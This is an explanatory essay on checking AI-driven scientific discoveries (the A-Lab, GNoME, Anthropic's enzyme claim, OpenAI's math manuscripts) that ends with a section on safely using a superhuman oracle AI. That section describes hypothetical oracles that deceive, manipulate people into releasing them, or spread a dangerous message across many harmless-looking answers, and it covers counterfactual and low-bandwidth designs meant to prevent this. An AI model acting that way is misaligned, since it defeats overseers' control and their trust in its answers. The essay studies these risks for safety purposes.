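In an *Author Correction* that Nature published in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The researchers dropped one more compound because they had mistakenly included it in the software's training data.

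The corrected article is called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel".

| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

The explanation about novelty is hard to reconcile with the original article, which said that 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports. The corrected supplement lists reports of the same or related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. Those 44 include 38 of the 42 that the A-Lab made, may have made or left for people to finish, but only six of the 15 that nobody obtained. The A-Lab therefore did best on materials that chemists had already made in some form.

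The new analysis answers part of the criticism. Szymanski and colleagues checked whether known compounds other than the target could explain each pattern, and they report that the 36 confirmed patterns fit satisfactorily only when they include the target. However, they count a partly disordered version of a target as the target. They point out that the Materials Project represents all its compounds as ordered because the calculations can't handle a site shared by two kinds of atom.

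The two groups are therefore partly judging different claims. By its developers' analysis, the A-Lab heated powders into a solid with roughly the predicted composition and framework in at least 36 of 40 cases. Leeman and colleagues found no case where the claim to have made a new compound with the predicted order held up. The A-Lab's results might satisfy an organization that uses them to decide which powders to mix, but one that wants to know whether the ordered structures exist would still need other measurements.

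The experiments took 17 days, and the correction appeared almost 26 months after the article. A copy of the corrected article on PubMed Central still has a one-sentence summary that credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

### How automation multiplies a systematic error

As in high-throughput screening, repeating a test helps remove random errors but not *systematic errors*, which push results in the same direction each time. If software mistakes a disordered compound for an ordered one, scanning the powder again will usually produce the same mistake.

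Suppose a robot runs 100 tests a day, and a bias in its software makes it pass 5% of bad samples. If all 100 samples are bad, it produces five false confirmations a day, or more than 1,800 a year. A chemist with the same bias who ran two tests a day would produce at most one every ten days, and would have more time to notice an odd result. If the 5% came from random noise instead, repeating every test that passed would reduce the robot's false confirmations to about one every four days.

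If ten of the 100 samples are good and all ten pass, about 31% of the day's confirmations are false. A self-driving laboratory that tests faster produces more true and false confirmations, but the share that are false stays the same.

The A-Lab handles mechanical faults well. If a robot arm drops a crucible, the affected task stops until someone fixes the problem. Such interruptions, including communication failures, occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% over 18 months and 2,455 samples. But if the software misreads an X-ray pattern, the work continues, because the software reports the wrong result in the same form as a correct one.

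A wrong result can also misdirect later experiments. Once the A-Lab's software classifies a product as more than half target, the laboratory stops looking for a better recipe. The software also records which pairs of ingredients react and what they form, and uses these records to rule out other recipes. The supplement's list of recorded reactions includes some that form the barium, zirconium and tin oxide and an oxide of potassium and manganese. Leeman and colleagues dispute that the A-Lab made either compound. If they are right, some of the software's records are wrong.

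### Why a second AI may not catch the mistake

Having another AI check the result may not catch an error if that AI relies on the first one's output or data. The A-Lab used two AI programs to analyze its patterns, but the second depended on the first. It adjusted the spacing of the atoms, the size of the particles and the proportions of the compounds that the neural network had named. The adjustments that Szymanski and colleagues list don't include adding a compound the network had missed. Both programs also used the target's calculated structure, which came from the same database as the proposal. When that structure was wrongly ordered, the second program had no independent information to correct it.

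The value of a second checker depends on how often it misses the errors that the first one misses. Suppose each checker misses 10% of bad candidates. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same one 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share that each checker misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

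| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Bad candidates passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

A weaker second checker can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If the second checker misses 30% of bad candidates but its misses are independent of the first checker's, the two together miss 3%. That is better than adding a checker that misses only 10% but whose misses have a 0.5 correlation with the first one's. A checker that is especially good at catching the bad candidates the first one misses could bring the figure below 1%.

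AI systems from different companies may accept the same false result if they learned from the same papers. A checker that reads only the proposer's explanation is even less likely to find a fact that the explanation leaves out. An AI checker can still catch arithmetic errors, unsuitable units or a badly designed experiment, since these don't depend on what the papers got wrong.

An organization can estimate how much two checkers' mistakes overlap by giving both checkers candidates it knows are bad. If each checker misses 10% of 1,000 bad candidates and their mistakes are independent, about ten candidates should get past both. If 60 get past both, the second checker is catching far fewer of the first one's misses than its 10% miss rate would suggest. But someone has to show by experiment that those candidates are bad, and the estimate may not apply to a new kind of candidate.

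### Controls and other safeguards

A *positive control* is a sample that should pass a test, and a *negative control* is one that should fail. Peltz's laboratory included three drugs that it knew blocked scarring as positive controls. For the A-Lab, known disordered compounds would make good negative controls. If the software reported one of them as the predicted ordered compound, the researchers would know they couldn't trust it to tell the two apart. One such control might be enough to expose the problem, because the software would probably make the same mistake every time.

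Running one control in every furnace load of eight would take up an eighth of the A-Lab's furnace capacity. Controls also detect only errors that affect the control samples themselves, so the software could pass a test on mixtures of two simple compounds and still misidentify a complicated phosphate. There is no true positive control for a material that nobody has made, so the laboratory has to use a similar material or a simulated pattern.

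In a *blind test*, whoever reads the result doesn't know what the sample should contain. The A-Lab's neural network had the target on its list of possible answers, which could have made it more likely to report the target when it wasn't there. The researchers could test for this by giving the network patterns from samples made for other purposes and including on its list a target that nobody had tried to make. This would take some computing but no extra furnace time. Blind tests with real samples take more work, because someone has to prepare the samples, hide their labels and record what they contain.

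A second measuring method helps if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. The A-Lab's developers used one to investigate a failed attempt to make a phosphate of calcium and chromium. They measured the elements in the sample and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, instead of the expected 0.66 or so, because much of the phosphate had evaporated. Leeman and colleagues note that many chemical societies require a composition measurement for any newly reported material, but in a mixture, such a measurement may give only the average of everything present. It also can't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one with the same formula.

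Neutron diffraction can make that distinction for some pairs of elements, because neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei instead of electrons. Leeman and colleagues cite a study that used it to show a slight preference for nickel over zinc at one site in a phosphate. The two metals are hard to tell apart there with X-rays. But neutron experiments need a reactor or an accelerator, so a laboratory couldn't run one on every sample at the A-Lab's speed.

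Releasing raw data takes little effort and lets outsiders look for errors the original team missed. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct measurements from images because they didn't have the originals. But if a robot put the wrong powder in a crucible or contaminated a sample, an outsider with only the data files might see an odd pattern and have no way to test the powder.

Manual re-measurement can catch some of those faults. A person takes some of the stored product, prepares it again and measures it for longer on a different instrument. The hand analysis behind the A-Lab's correction was a more limited check because it used the original scans. If an expert needed half a day to re-measure and interpret each sample, the 40 reported successes would take 20 working days, longer than the robots took to run all the experiments. A laboratory running 100 tests a day would need two or three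 full-time experts to re-measure 5% of its samples. It would have to choose some of those samples at random, since re-measuring only the suspicious ones would miss wrong results that look normal.

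## Announcing AI discoveries before they are confirmed

When chemists doubted the A-Lab's results, its developers at least had X-ray scans to re-examine. Other developers have announced discoveries when most of the candidates were still only computer predictions.

### Five kinds of claim

A developer can make five kinds of claim about a candidate, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
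|---|---|
| An AI proposed it | A dated statement definite enough to test |
| A computation predicts it | The calculation, and its record on candidates with known results |
| Someone has made it | Measurements that identify the product and rule out known alternatives |
| It has the promised property | A test of that property, with controls |
| Others have replicated the result | The same result from people and equipment outside the developer's control |

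For something that already exists in nature, such as an enzyme, the third claim is instead that someone has shown it exists. Claims about the same candidate can also differ in strength. Peltz's laboratory measured vorinostat's effect on scarring in organoids, but its effect on patients with liver fibrosis is still a prediction.

Computers can produce evidence for the first two claims across millions of candidates. The other three usually require laboratory work on each candidate, so an announcement of millions of discoveries is almost certainly about predictions.

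Experiments can't show whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

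### Google DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced Google DeepMind's "discovery of 2.2 million new crystals" and likened it to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The company's AI system, GNoME, generates possible crystals and predicts whether each is stable, meaning it wouldn't break down into other compounds with lower energy. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the predictions, and GNoME learns from the results. The company said it had raised its "discovery rate" from under 10% to over 80%. That rate measures how often the slower calculation agreed with GNoME, which may be very different from how often a laboratory could make the crystal.

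All 2.2 million crystals are stable compared with previously known compounds, but only about 380,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared the new crystals with each other. The other 1.8 million aren't necessarily impossible to make, since diamond exists despite having a higher energy than graphite. But the headline figure includes these 1.8 million even though the company calculated that each has a more stable alternative.

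The company searched the literature and found that other research groups had already made 736 of the crystals. The accompanying Nature article, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), counts these among the stable structures. The 736 are about one in 520 of the 380,000 stable structures, or one in 3,000 of the full list. Neither fraction is a success rate, because chemists had probably never tried to make most of the others, and published papers leave out most failures. If chemists had tried and failed to make another 5,000 of the crystals, the search might still have found only the 736 successes.

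The 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME can find real compounds, but they don't show how many of its other predictions are wrong. Merchant and Cubuk also cited the A-Lab's claim of 41 new materials, which the lab's developers have since corrected.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten at random from the 384,870 in the database of stable structures and matched all ten to known structure types. In most cases, they first had to undo an ordering of the atoms that they considered unlikely. Many of the A-Lab's targets had the same problem. With a sample of ten, the 95% lower bound on the share of the database with known structure types is about 74%, so up to about a quarter could still have new ones.

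The database as a whole had other problems. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds of radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities, such as actinium, and another 23,529 of other highly radioactive elements. Together these make up about 11% of the entries. About a third of the entries fall into four symmetry types, all without a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types has no centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute most of this difference to artificial ordering.

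They concluded that GNoME had produced "a list of proposed compounds", because nobody had shown that any of them did anything useful. They had found no strikingly novel compounds, though they expected some existed, and they considered the underlying method sound.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, go further and write that the overwhelming majority of the proposed crystals failed at least one of the three criteria. That overstates the evidence, because Cheetham and Seshadri looked through about 260 entries individually and chose only ten of them at random. Google DeepMind stands by "all claims" in its paper, according to a statement quoted by Silicon Republic. In its 2026 essay on AI agents, however, Google DeepMind calls the top-scoring materials from AlphaEvolve "leads, not final results", a description that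 would also have suited GNoME's crystals.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, the company's AI model, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

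About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, they scanned more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One of the 20, found mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, has the enzyme's gene next to a row of short DNA repeats like those in CRISPR. Anthropic named this system ART, and its scientists then built it in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce short RNAs.

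Anthropic's own laboratory had measured activity in the repeats, but the company didn't know what the system does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement that the finding was "preliminary" but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The Financial Express headline left out the uncertainty and called it a "new gene-editing tool". Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

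Anthropic's claim of novelty was also narrower than the headlines suggested. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize key features of the wider system, including the repeats and an additional protein.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider, a Russian news site citing the same New York Times investigation, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified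 the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript to Claude and worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders can't easily verify these claims. Two groups that analyse the same data may well notice the same pattern, so the match alone doesn't show that Claude used Mestre's work. Penadés had a similar worry when Co-Scientist reproduced his unpublished hypothesis. He emailed Google, which told him the system had not seen his work.

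If Mestre's account of his own research is correct, ART is more likely to be real, because two groups found it. But Anthropic's claim to have found it first would be weaker, whether or not Claude learned anything from him.

Anthropic gave readers more information for judging a separate project, described in its *Claude accelerates protein design*. Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. Two outside laboratories ran the tests. The company cautioned that a strong binder is "just the first step" towards a drug. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* adds that six of the comparisons involved past design contests. Claude had access to the entries in four of these, but was told not to start from existing binders.

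### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems", but it didn't name the problems or publish any proofs then, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The proofs followed on 6 October in the 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that the proofs not checked by computer might contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

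A formal check of a proof serves as both measurement and replication, since anyone can run it again. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The company said it found the problems in an internal audit. A representative told the website Retraction Watch that it had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

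The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This is not an estimate of the error rate, because a day's corrections did not come from checking a random sample. OpenAI could have asked experts to read 59 randomly chosen results from those without a formal check. If they had found no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on that group's error rate would have been about 5%.

Formal checking can't confirm laboratory claims in the same way. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a system in which an AI states its assumptions, a scientist approves them and Lean checks the reasoning that follows. In four simple tasks, such as predicting how coffee cools, the scientist had to read 16 to 97 lines per task instead of full proofs of 115 to 428 lines, which saves effort in checking the argument.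 But Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so if someone has mismeasured the coffee's temperature, a valid proof can still give the wrong answer.

### What journals, databases and guidelines require

Scientific journals have no common rule about when a prediction needs an experiment. Leeman and colleagues noted in their criticism of the A-Lab that many chemistry societies expect a composition measurement for any new material. Yet Nature published the GNoME paper, whose evidence was calculations and crystals that other groups had made. Journal rules also don't apply to company websites or code repositories, where Anthropic and OpenAI announced their results.

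Structural databases have clearer policies. Since 2006, the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, has accepted only structures based largely on experimental measurements. Its US website also displays AlphaFold predictions but labels them as computed models. The Materials Project, by contrast, collects calculated properties, and Google DeepMind contributed the 380,000 crystals it predicted to be stable. An entry there is a prediction unless other evidence shows that someone has made the compound. Cheetham and Seshadri want researchers to compare predicted compounds with the literature more carefully before adding them to a database.

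Mathematicians now have some guidance on AI results. OpenAI set up an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, and consulted it before the October release. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or name the model, and that the panel has not endorsed the results.

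Google DeepMind suggests "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a key insight. Such a card could show how much help Anthropic's scientists gave Claude, but it wouldn't settle the dispute with Mestre, which is about what Claude had learned beforehand.

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers of work by AI research agents. They examined 24 systems, mostly in computing, and found that code had been released for 83% of them. The random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Checks that the results were new were also reported for only 38%, but Ding and colleagues treat this figure as a rough guide because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about it.

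### Registering hypotheses before testing them

Bisht and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to register every hypothesis in a central public repository before anyone tests it in a simulation or automated experiment. Medical researchers already have to register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results or to publish only successful trials. An AI system that generates and tests hypotheses automatically could produce many more selectively reported results than a person could. It could also register each hypothesis with a single automated request, which would mostly remove the extra work that deters many human researchers.

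The failures recorded in the repository could also help train later AI systems, which now learn mostly from published successes. The repository could reveal duplicated tests, too. Bisht and colleagues had 12 leading models propose extensions to published research and found that models from different companies produced very similar ideas. For papers on AI in materials science, asking ten models for one hypothesis each, instead of asking one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. Laboratories that consult different AI systems may therefore use their scarce tests on the same candidates without knowing it.

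One difficulty is that the registration requirement applies too early. GNoME's developers ran hundreds of millions of calculations, and registering each candidate before calculating would have filled the repository with crystals that nobody intended to make. Requiring registration only before a physical test would have produced 57 entries for the A-Lab's targets, few enough for outsiders to read.

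A repository could also reward guessing. If a company registered a million hypotheses and one in a thousand turned out to be right, it could point to a thousand correct predictions, each with a date. Readers would need to see the 999,000 wrong ones before giving the company any credit.

Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that compliance would be hard to achieve. A drug company may not want competitors to see its candidates, and early publication can jeopardize a patent. The repository could accept a digital fingerprint of each hypothesis, which would let the company prove later what it had registered without revealing it now. But nobody else could learn from a failure or avoid repeating it until the company disclosed the hypothesis.

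A laboratory could also run its tests first and register only the candidates that passed. Bisht and colleagues reply that when registration is this easy, avoiding it would have to be deliberate. Time-stamped instrument records would help expose such cheating. The repository would need a deadline for reporting results, because a laboratory could otherwise register all its hypotheses and never report the failures.

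A dated entry from 2022 could have proved what Mestre knew without forcing him to publish, but it would not have shown whether Claude had learned from his drafts.

### Releasing results early

Announcing candidates early lets other laboratories test them. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, cited a study in a talk in which Miura and colleagues used the GNoME database to help make new materials. Early release also establishes who predicted what. Mestre's group had worked on its enzymes for four years without publishing, but Anthropic announced first. When a developer has more candidates than it can test, keeping them private until it has confirmed them all could delay useful work for decades.

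The main objection to early release is that it leaves the checking to other people. Each of OpenAI's results took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need about 15 years to check all 722. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that researchers may struggle to verify the papers before they attract wider attention. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, which would cover some of the cost of checking them.

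Untested claims can also attract trust and money that would otherwise go to work with better evidence. Amodei presented ART to the Security Council before any outside scientist had reviewed the preprint, and in the same speech predicted "profound progress in the near future" on disease. A government that increases its research budget because of such a speech is unlikely to reverse the decision if ART turns out to have no use.

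Nearly all the benefits of early release come from the data, which a developer can release without calling them discoveries. Miura and colleagues would have had the same list if Google DeepMind had announced 380,000 predictions. Mathematicians could have begun checking the same 722 manuscripts if these had been called candidate proofs. A more modest announcement would probably attract fewer people to check the results, which is a loss, but it would also give people less encouragement to rely on them unchecked.

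### Three successes from three tests or from 300

An announcement should state how many candidates the AI generated, how many of those were selected by people or software, how many a laboratory tested, how many failed, and who ran the tests. Without this information, readers can't tell how impressive a success is.

Suppose an AI generates 300 candidate drugs, and its developer announces that three passed a laboratory test that wrongly passes 1% of useless drugs. The developer may have picked three candidates, tested only those, and found that all three passed. Or it may have tested all 300 and announced the three that passed.

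| | Three tested | All 300 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3 | 3 |
| Failed | 0 | 297 |
| Plausible pass rate, at 95% confidence | above 37% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Chance of at least three passes if every drug is useless | one in a million | 58% |

An announcement that three drugs passed a test could describe the same molecules and show the same graphs whether the developer tested three drugs or 300. Three passes from three tests would be strong evidence that the developer has a good way of choosing drugs. But if the test wrongly passes 1% of ineffective drugs, a developer that tested 300 should expect three passes on average even if none of the drugs work.

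The developer with 297 failures could still have made a real discovery. Repeating the test on the three drugs would remove most of the doubt about whether their results were due to chance, but it would not rule out a systematic error in the test.

Reporting how many candidates the AI generated is no substitute for reporting how many the laboratory tested, since the AI generated 300 in both cases. OpenAI usefully said it had posed about 4,000 problems, and it published results in 372 families. But the remaining problems aren't all failures, because the company published only results it judged significant enough. To estimate the model's success rate, mathematicians would also need to know how many of its attempted proofs were wrong.

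A full disclosure can be short. For Peltz's main comparison, it might read: "Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of target. Peltz's laboratory tested five compounds aimed at these targets in human liver organoids. Four reduced scarring, and one was ineffective and toxic. Google contributed to the cost. This work has not yet included tests of these compounds in patients with liver fibrosis."

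## Whether checking capacity limits the safe use of a superhuman question-answering AI

Chemists could see what was missing from the A-Lab's evidence because they knew the subject better than its software did. Nobody would have that advantage over an oracle that knew far more than any person. The number of its answers people could safely use might then depend on how many they could test. The argument has four steps:

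1. The oracle's answers may be wrong or deceptive.
2. People can't tell which ones are by reading them.
3. An empirical check can tell them.
4. People can therefore safely act only on answers they have checked, so safe use can't exceed checking capacity.

The argument matters mainly for answers that could do serious harm.

### From containment to testing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

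Much of their concern was that an oracle could talk people into giving it more power. In a passage quoted in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017), they warn that it could offer a world without war or disease and work out which arguments would persuade each person. Proposed safeguards include physically confining the oracle, limiting it to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after every question, but none of these shows whether its answers are right. Sarma and Hay add that an oracle could give hard-to-verify answers that advance a plan its users know nothing about.

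In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an oracle that has no reason to manipulate its readers but gives useful answers about a treatment only if someone is prepared to test that treatment. They didn't work out how much testing this would take.

### Small risks over thousands of answers

Suppose each unchecked answer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one of *n* answers does so is

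1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 5,000 unchecked answers, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 99%. If a laboratory perfectly checked 4,000 of them and people acted on the other 1,000 unchecked, the chance would still be 63%. To keep it below 10%, people could act on no more than 105 unchecked answers.

A more reliable oracle would change this. If each answer carried a risk of one in 100,000, acting on all 5,000 without checking them would carry a total risk of about 5%. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong, because some unchecked answers may be safe enough to act on. But someone has to know that the risk is this low, and by the rule of three, showing it by random testing would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, or 144 years at 40 tests a week.

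The calculation also assumes that harmful answers occur independently, which is doubtful if the oracle is deceptive. Suppose instead that there is a one in 1,000 chance that all its answers are harmful, and otherwise none are. The chance of any harm from 5,000 answers would then be only 0.1%, but if harm did occur, all 5,000 answers would be harmful. The average number of harmful answers would still be five, the same as if they occurred independently.

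### How the counterfactual oracle works

As a deliberate worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it chooses whichever answer brings the most reward, and that at least one answer would lead people to release it from confinement, after which it could obtain the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Its operators could prevent this by switching it off before anyone read its answer, but then it would have no reason to write a useful one.

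An answer can also come true because people believe it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors who believe the prediction may withdraw their money and bankrupt the company, which makes the oracle look accurate.

The *counterfactual oracle* is meant to remove both incentives. People ask it to predict something they can later measure, such as how much a drug reduces scarring. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines what happens next.

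- Usually, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. People then read the answer.
- Occasionally, an *erasure event* occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the measured result, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*ₑ is 1 if an erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise, *F* is the measured result, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports the average result it expects. One example is −(*F* − *o*)².

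Suppose the oracle considers it equally likely that a drug will reduce scarring by 40% or by 80%. If it answers 60, it will be off by 20 either way and score −400. If it answers 80, it will score either 0 or −1,600, for an average of −800. Its best answer is 60. Multiplying by *I*ₑ doesn't change which answer is best, because every answer scores zero when people read it.

Everitt and colleagues consider this oracle's incentives safer than those of an ordinary oracle because it never has both the ability to influence the world and an incentive to do so. It can gain a reward only when its answer is hidden and can't influence anyone, so it gains nothing from influencing the world through the answers people read.

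The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was erased unread, the company made a fixed profit. If it was published, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. With training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

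This matters less for many laboratory questions. A prediction that a molecule blocks an enzyme doesn't affect whether it does, no matter who reads it, but it might affect whether a company decides to develop the molecule.

### 10,000 questions and 100 experiments

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle will give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment will work only if the treatment is actually tested when the answer is erased. Without the test, the automated system has nothing to compare the answer with, so the oracle has no incentive to be accurate.

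Suppose people ask 10,000 questions about drugs, each with a 1% chance of erasure. They would run about 100 experiments, usually between 80 and 120. A laboratory that can run 40 tests a week would need two and a half weeks for 100 experiments, but nearly five years to test all 10,000 answers.

If the design works, people can therefore safely ask more questions than they can check. The number they can ask is their checking capacity divided by the erasure rate, or 4,000 a week in this example. The limit still depends on how many real experiments they can run, but they need only one for every 100 questions.

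The laboratory also has to be able to test any of the 10,000 drugs, because nobody knows in advance which answers the random draw will erase. If 3,000 of the drugs were too difficult to make, the oracle would have no incentive to answer accurately about them. The people asking must specify in advance exactly what the laboratory will measure, so that the automated system can score the answer.

One erasure event can cover several questions, with their scores added together. But if a single draw with a 1% chance of erasure covered all 10,000 questions, the laboratory would have a 99% chance of running no experiments and a 1% chance of running 10,000. The average would still be 100 experiments, but separate draws would suit a laboratory with a fixed weekly capacity much better.

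The design is harder to apply when the oracle proposes the drug itself, because scoring a hidden proposal requires making the proposed molecule. An automated laboratory could do this without anyone reading the answer, but the oracle would then be controlling laboratory equipment, so its hidden answers could affect the world. The laboratory could avoid this by having people or simpler software list the molecules and asking the oracle only to predict how each one will perform.

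After an erasure, people also must not ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second oracle's answer, even though the purpose was to get a prediction unaffected by any oracle.

In theory, a lower erasure rate would leave the oracle's best answer unchanged, and at 0.1% the laboratory would need only about ten experiments. But an oracle that learns from its rewards learns only from erasures, so a lower rate would slow its improvement. Good incentives also don't guarantee accuracy. If all 100 tested predictions proved correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be about 3%, or 300 wrong answers in 10,000. The design also assumes that the oracle chooses its answers to maximize this reward and can't manipulate the automated system.

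*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a variant in which no answers are actually erased. The oracle plans its answers using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen. Its training data contain no cases of this, so Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. The oracle still needs data about what drugs do.

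### Short answers from an approved list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can write. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. More generally, people list answers that they are confident can't help it escape, and the oracle chooses one. For example, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

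This makes manipulation harder but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people act on the answer, so every question needs a real outcome. For 10,000 drug questions, that would mean 10,000 experiments rather than about 100.

For some questions, checking a single answer would require two projects. For example, if people ask an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding its choice and another project chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

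The oracle must pursue only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it might spread a dangerous message over a series of individually harmless answers. Several oracles run together could do the same. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe, and people want to choose among 1,024 molecules, which takes ten bits. One oracle could narrow the list to 32 molecules, and a second could choose among those. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this is safe only if people can verify the first answer before they run the second oracle. But a laboratory might have to test all 1,024 molecules to confirm that the best one is among the 32.

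### Proofs, predictors and a few valuable questions

An obvious objection to the capacity argument is that a formal proof can be checked without a laboratory. Sarma and Hay recommend connecting computer algebra systems, which calculate answers to mathematical problems, with theorem provers that can check those answers. They suggest that such tools could also help prove that parts of an AI system work as intended.

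Checking capacity does not limit the use of mathematical answers that have formal proofs, but it still limits the use of answers about drugs or materials, because a proof about a drug would rest on assumptions that only experiments can test.

A second objection is that one experiment can support many answers. People could ask an oracle for a program that predicts toxicity instead of asking it about 30,000 molecules one at a time. They could test the program on a random sample of the molecules and use it on the rest. Unlike the oracle, the finished program can't change its behaviour after the test. Scientific theories reduce the need for testing in a similar way, since an engineer can use a well-tested law of physics without repeating the experiments for every bridge.

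The program can still contain errors too rare to show up in a random sample. If the molecules come from a source unconnected to the oracle, people may never use the few that are wrongly labeled safe. But a deceptive oracle that wrote the program could know which molecules these are and later recommend them. People should therefore trust a tested predictor more when someone other than the oracle chooses what to use it on.

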